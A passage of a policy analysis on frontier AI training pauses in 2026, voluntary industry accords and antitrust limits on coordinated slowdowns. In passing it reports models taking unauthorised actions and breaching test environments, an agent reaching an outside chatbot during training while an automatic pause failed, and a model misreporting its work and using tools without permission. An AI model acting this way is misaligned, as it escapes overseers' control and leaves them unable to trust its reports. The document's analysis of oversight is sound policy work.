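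In June, Anthropic instead proposed that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause in frontier training to give alignment research and institutions time to adapt, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The Executive Brief reports that Anthropic said every frontier laboratory would need to agree and governments would need to support the plan. Amodei's assurance about Anthropic's own conduct is now much looser. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

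A company can rewrite its own pledge when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did. This is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a law, which they couldn't rewrite. Anthropic also held back some training later the same year, so rewriting the pledge didn't mean it would never stop.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five decisions to stop or postpone work:

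| Company and date | What triggered the decision | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, disclosed by 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models, including three breaches during tests | Some training, and cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the riskier training environments |
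| OpenAI, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot during training | The affected run, then training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and done more adversarial testing |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Poor results in GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests | The release of that model | For good, though OpenAI kept the base model |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to the company | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

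OpenAI's August pause involved more than a two-week delay. Help Net Security reports that the company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and on 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the largest run.

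Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

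A company's own mechanism for stopping a run can fail, as OpenAI's did in September. Its automatic pause was meant to take effect if staff couldn't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). The pause failed on 20 September, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In its safety case for that run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A regulator who depended on the company to enforce a checkpoint limit would have been at least as late.

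OpenAI then stopped much more than the affected run. It set conditions for resuming instead of a date, and its later account doesn't say how long the pause lasted. In November, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these cases to a release ban on a model that a company has already paid to train. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These are alignment failures, so a limit based only on capability might not have stopped the release.

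OpenAI also lost less from the cancellation than it might seem. It hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models, so it kept most of what it had paid for. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and still had a flagship model to sell. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company might be much less willing to obey a limit if it also had to throw away the base model.

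Anthropic's six-week delay is the best example of restraint before the money is spent, because it postponed the expensive part of the run. The delay may be extended if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at flagging misuse.

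Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading doesn't show why people bought the shares, but it doesn't support the idea that a short delay will automatically lower a company's share price.

Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI signed its agreements with four independent assessors only in November, after its pauses had begun. METR's review of Anthropic covered the company's pace, not its pauses. An evaluator with full access to Anthropic could confirm the delay from records of what its clusters were running, but according to Mowshowitz, no evaluator has that much access yet. Monitoring the power supply from outside wouldn't confirm the delay, because chips that aren't training the next model can serve customers and use about as much electricity.

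This record is modest evidence that developers can stop work when they want to. They chose when to stop and decided when it was safe to resume, and they mostly acted after something had gone wrong. The longest interruption with a known length lasted about six weeks. None of the five decisions required a company to write off a frontier base model, and no law threatened a ban, so they don't show whether the prospect of a ban would deter a training run.

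Not all competitors stopped either. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Stanton, Amodei warned that one company breaking ranks could endanger the public, however careful the others were.

### Agreements between companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September, covers more companies than the pauses did. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

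Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains how those parts are meant to work. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and gets any problems fixed, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

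A checkpoint limit would need much of what the accord provides, since somebody has to measure a model during training. But the accord doesn't set a level of ability at which training must stop. It also has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a term with no legal force, and his administration wants stronger safeguards without slower development. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", and any future ban based on that term would depend heavily on the definition.

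Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. It could write the shared tests that a capability limit needs. Deciding when its members must stop training would be harder because of competition law.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and concern for safety isn't necessarily a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Companies that agree on a security standard would probably have a better defence than companies that agree to delay their next models by six months. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally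 challenging" and will need government support. Four consumers sued in September over an alleged deal to slow development, and a court may use their case to rule on whether such agreements are legal.

A company may still decide to slow down on its own. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top-level model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Because of the legal concerns, he advised against announcing or promising anything. Silence might keep the company out of court, but it would make the restraint nearly useless to a rival that needed reassurance before slowing down. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might adjust its pace jointly with other laboratories, though he admitted that some might refuse, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).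 A joint arrangement requires each company to know what the others are doing, and antitrust lawyers worry about that sort of contact.

In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Mowshowitz liked this answer and thinks companies face no antitrust problem if they agree to something in response to a law or a lawsuit. He is probably right about a statute that requires every developer to stop, but a settlement negotiated between competitors would be riskier.

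Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a statute more likely. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Developers setting training budgets for 2027 have to guess which of them is right, and whether any law that passes would cover models they use only internally.
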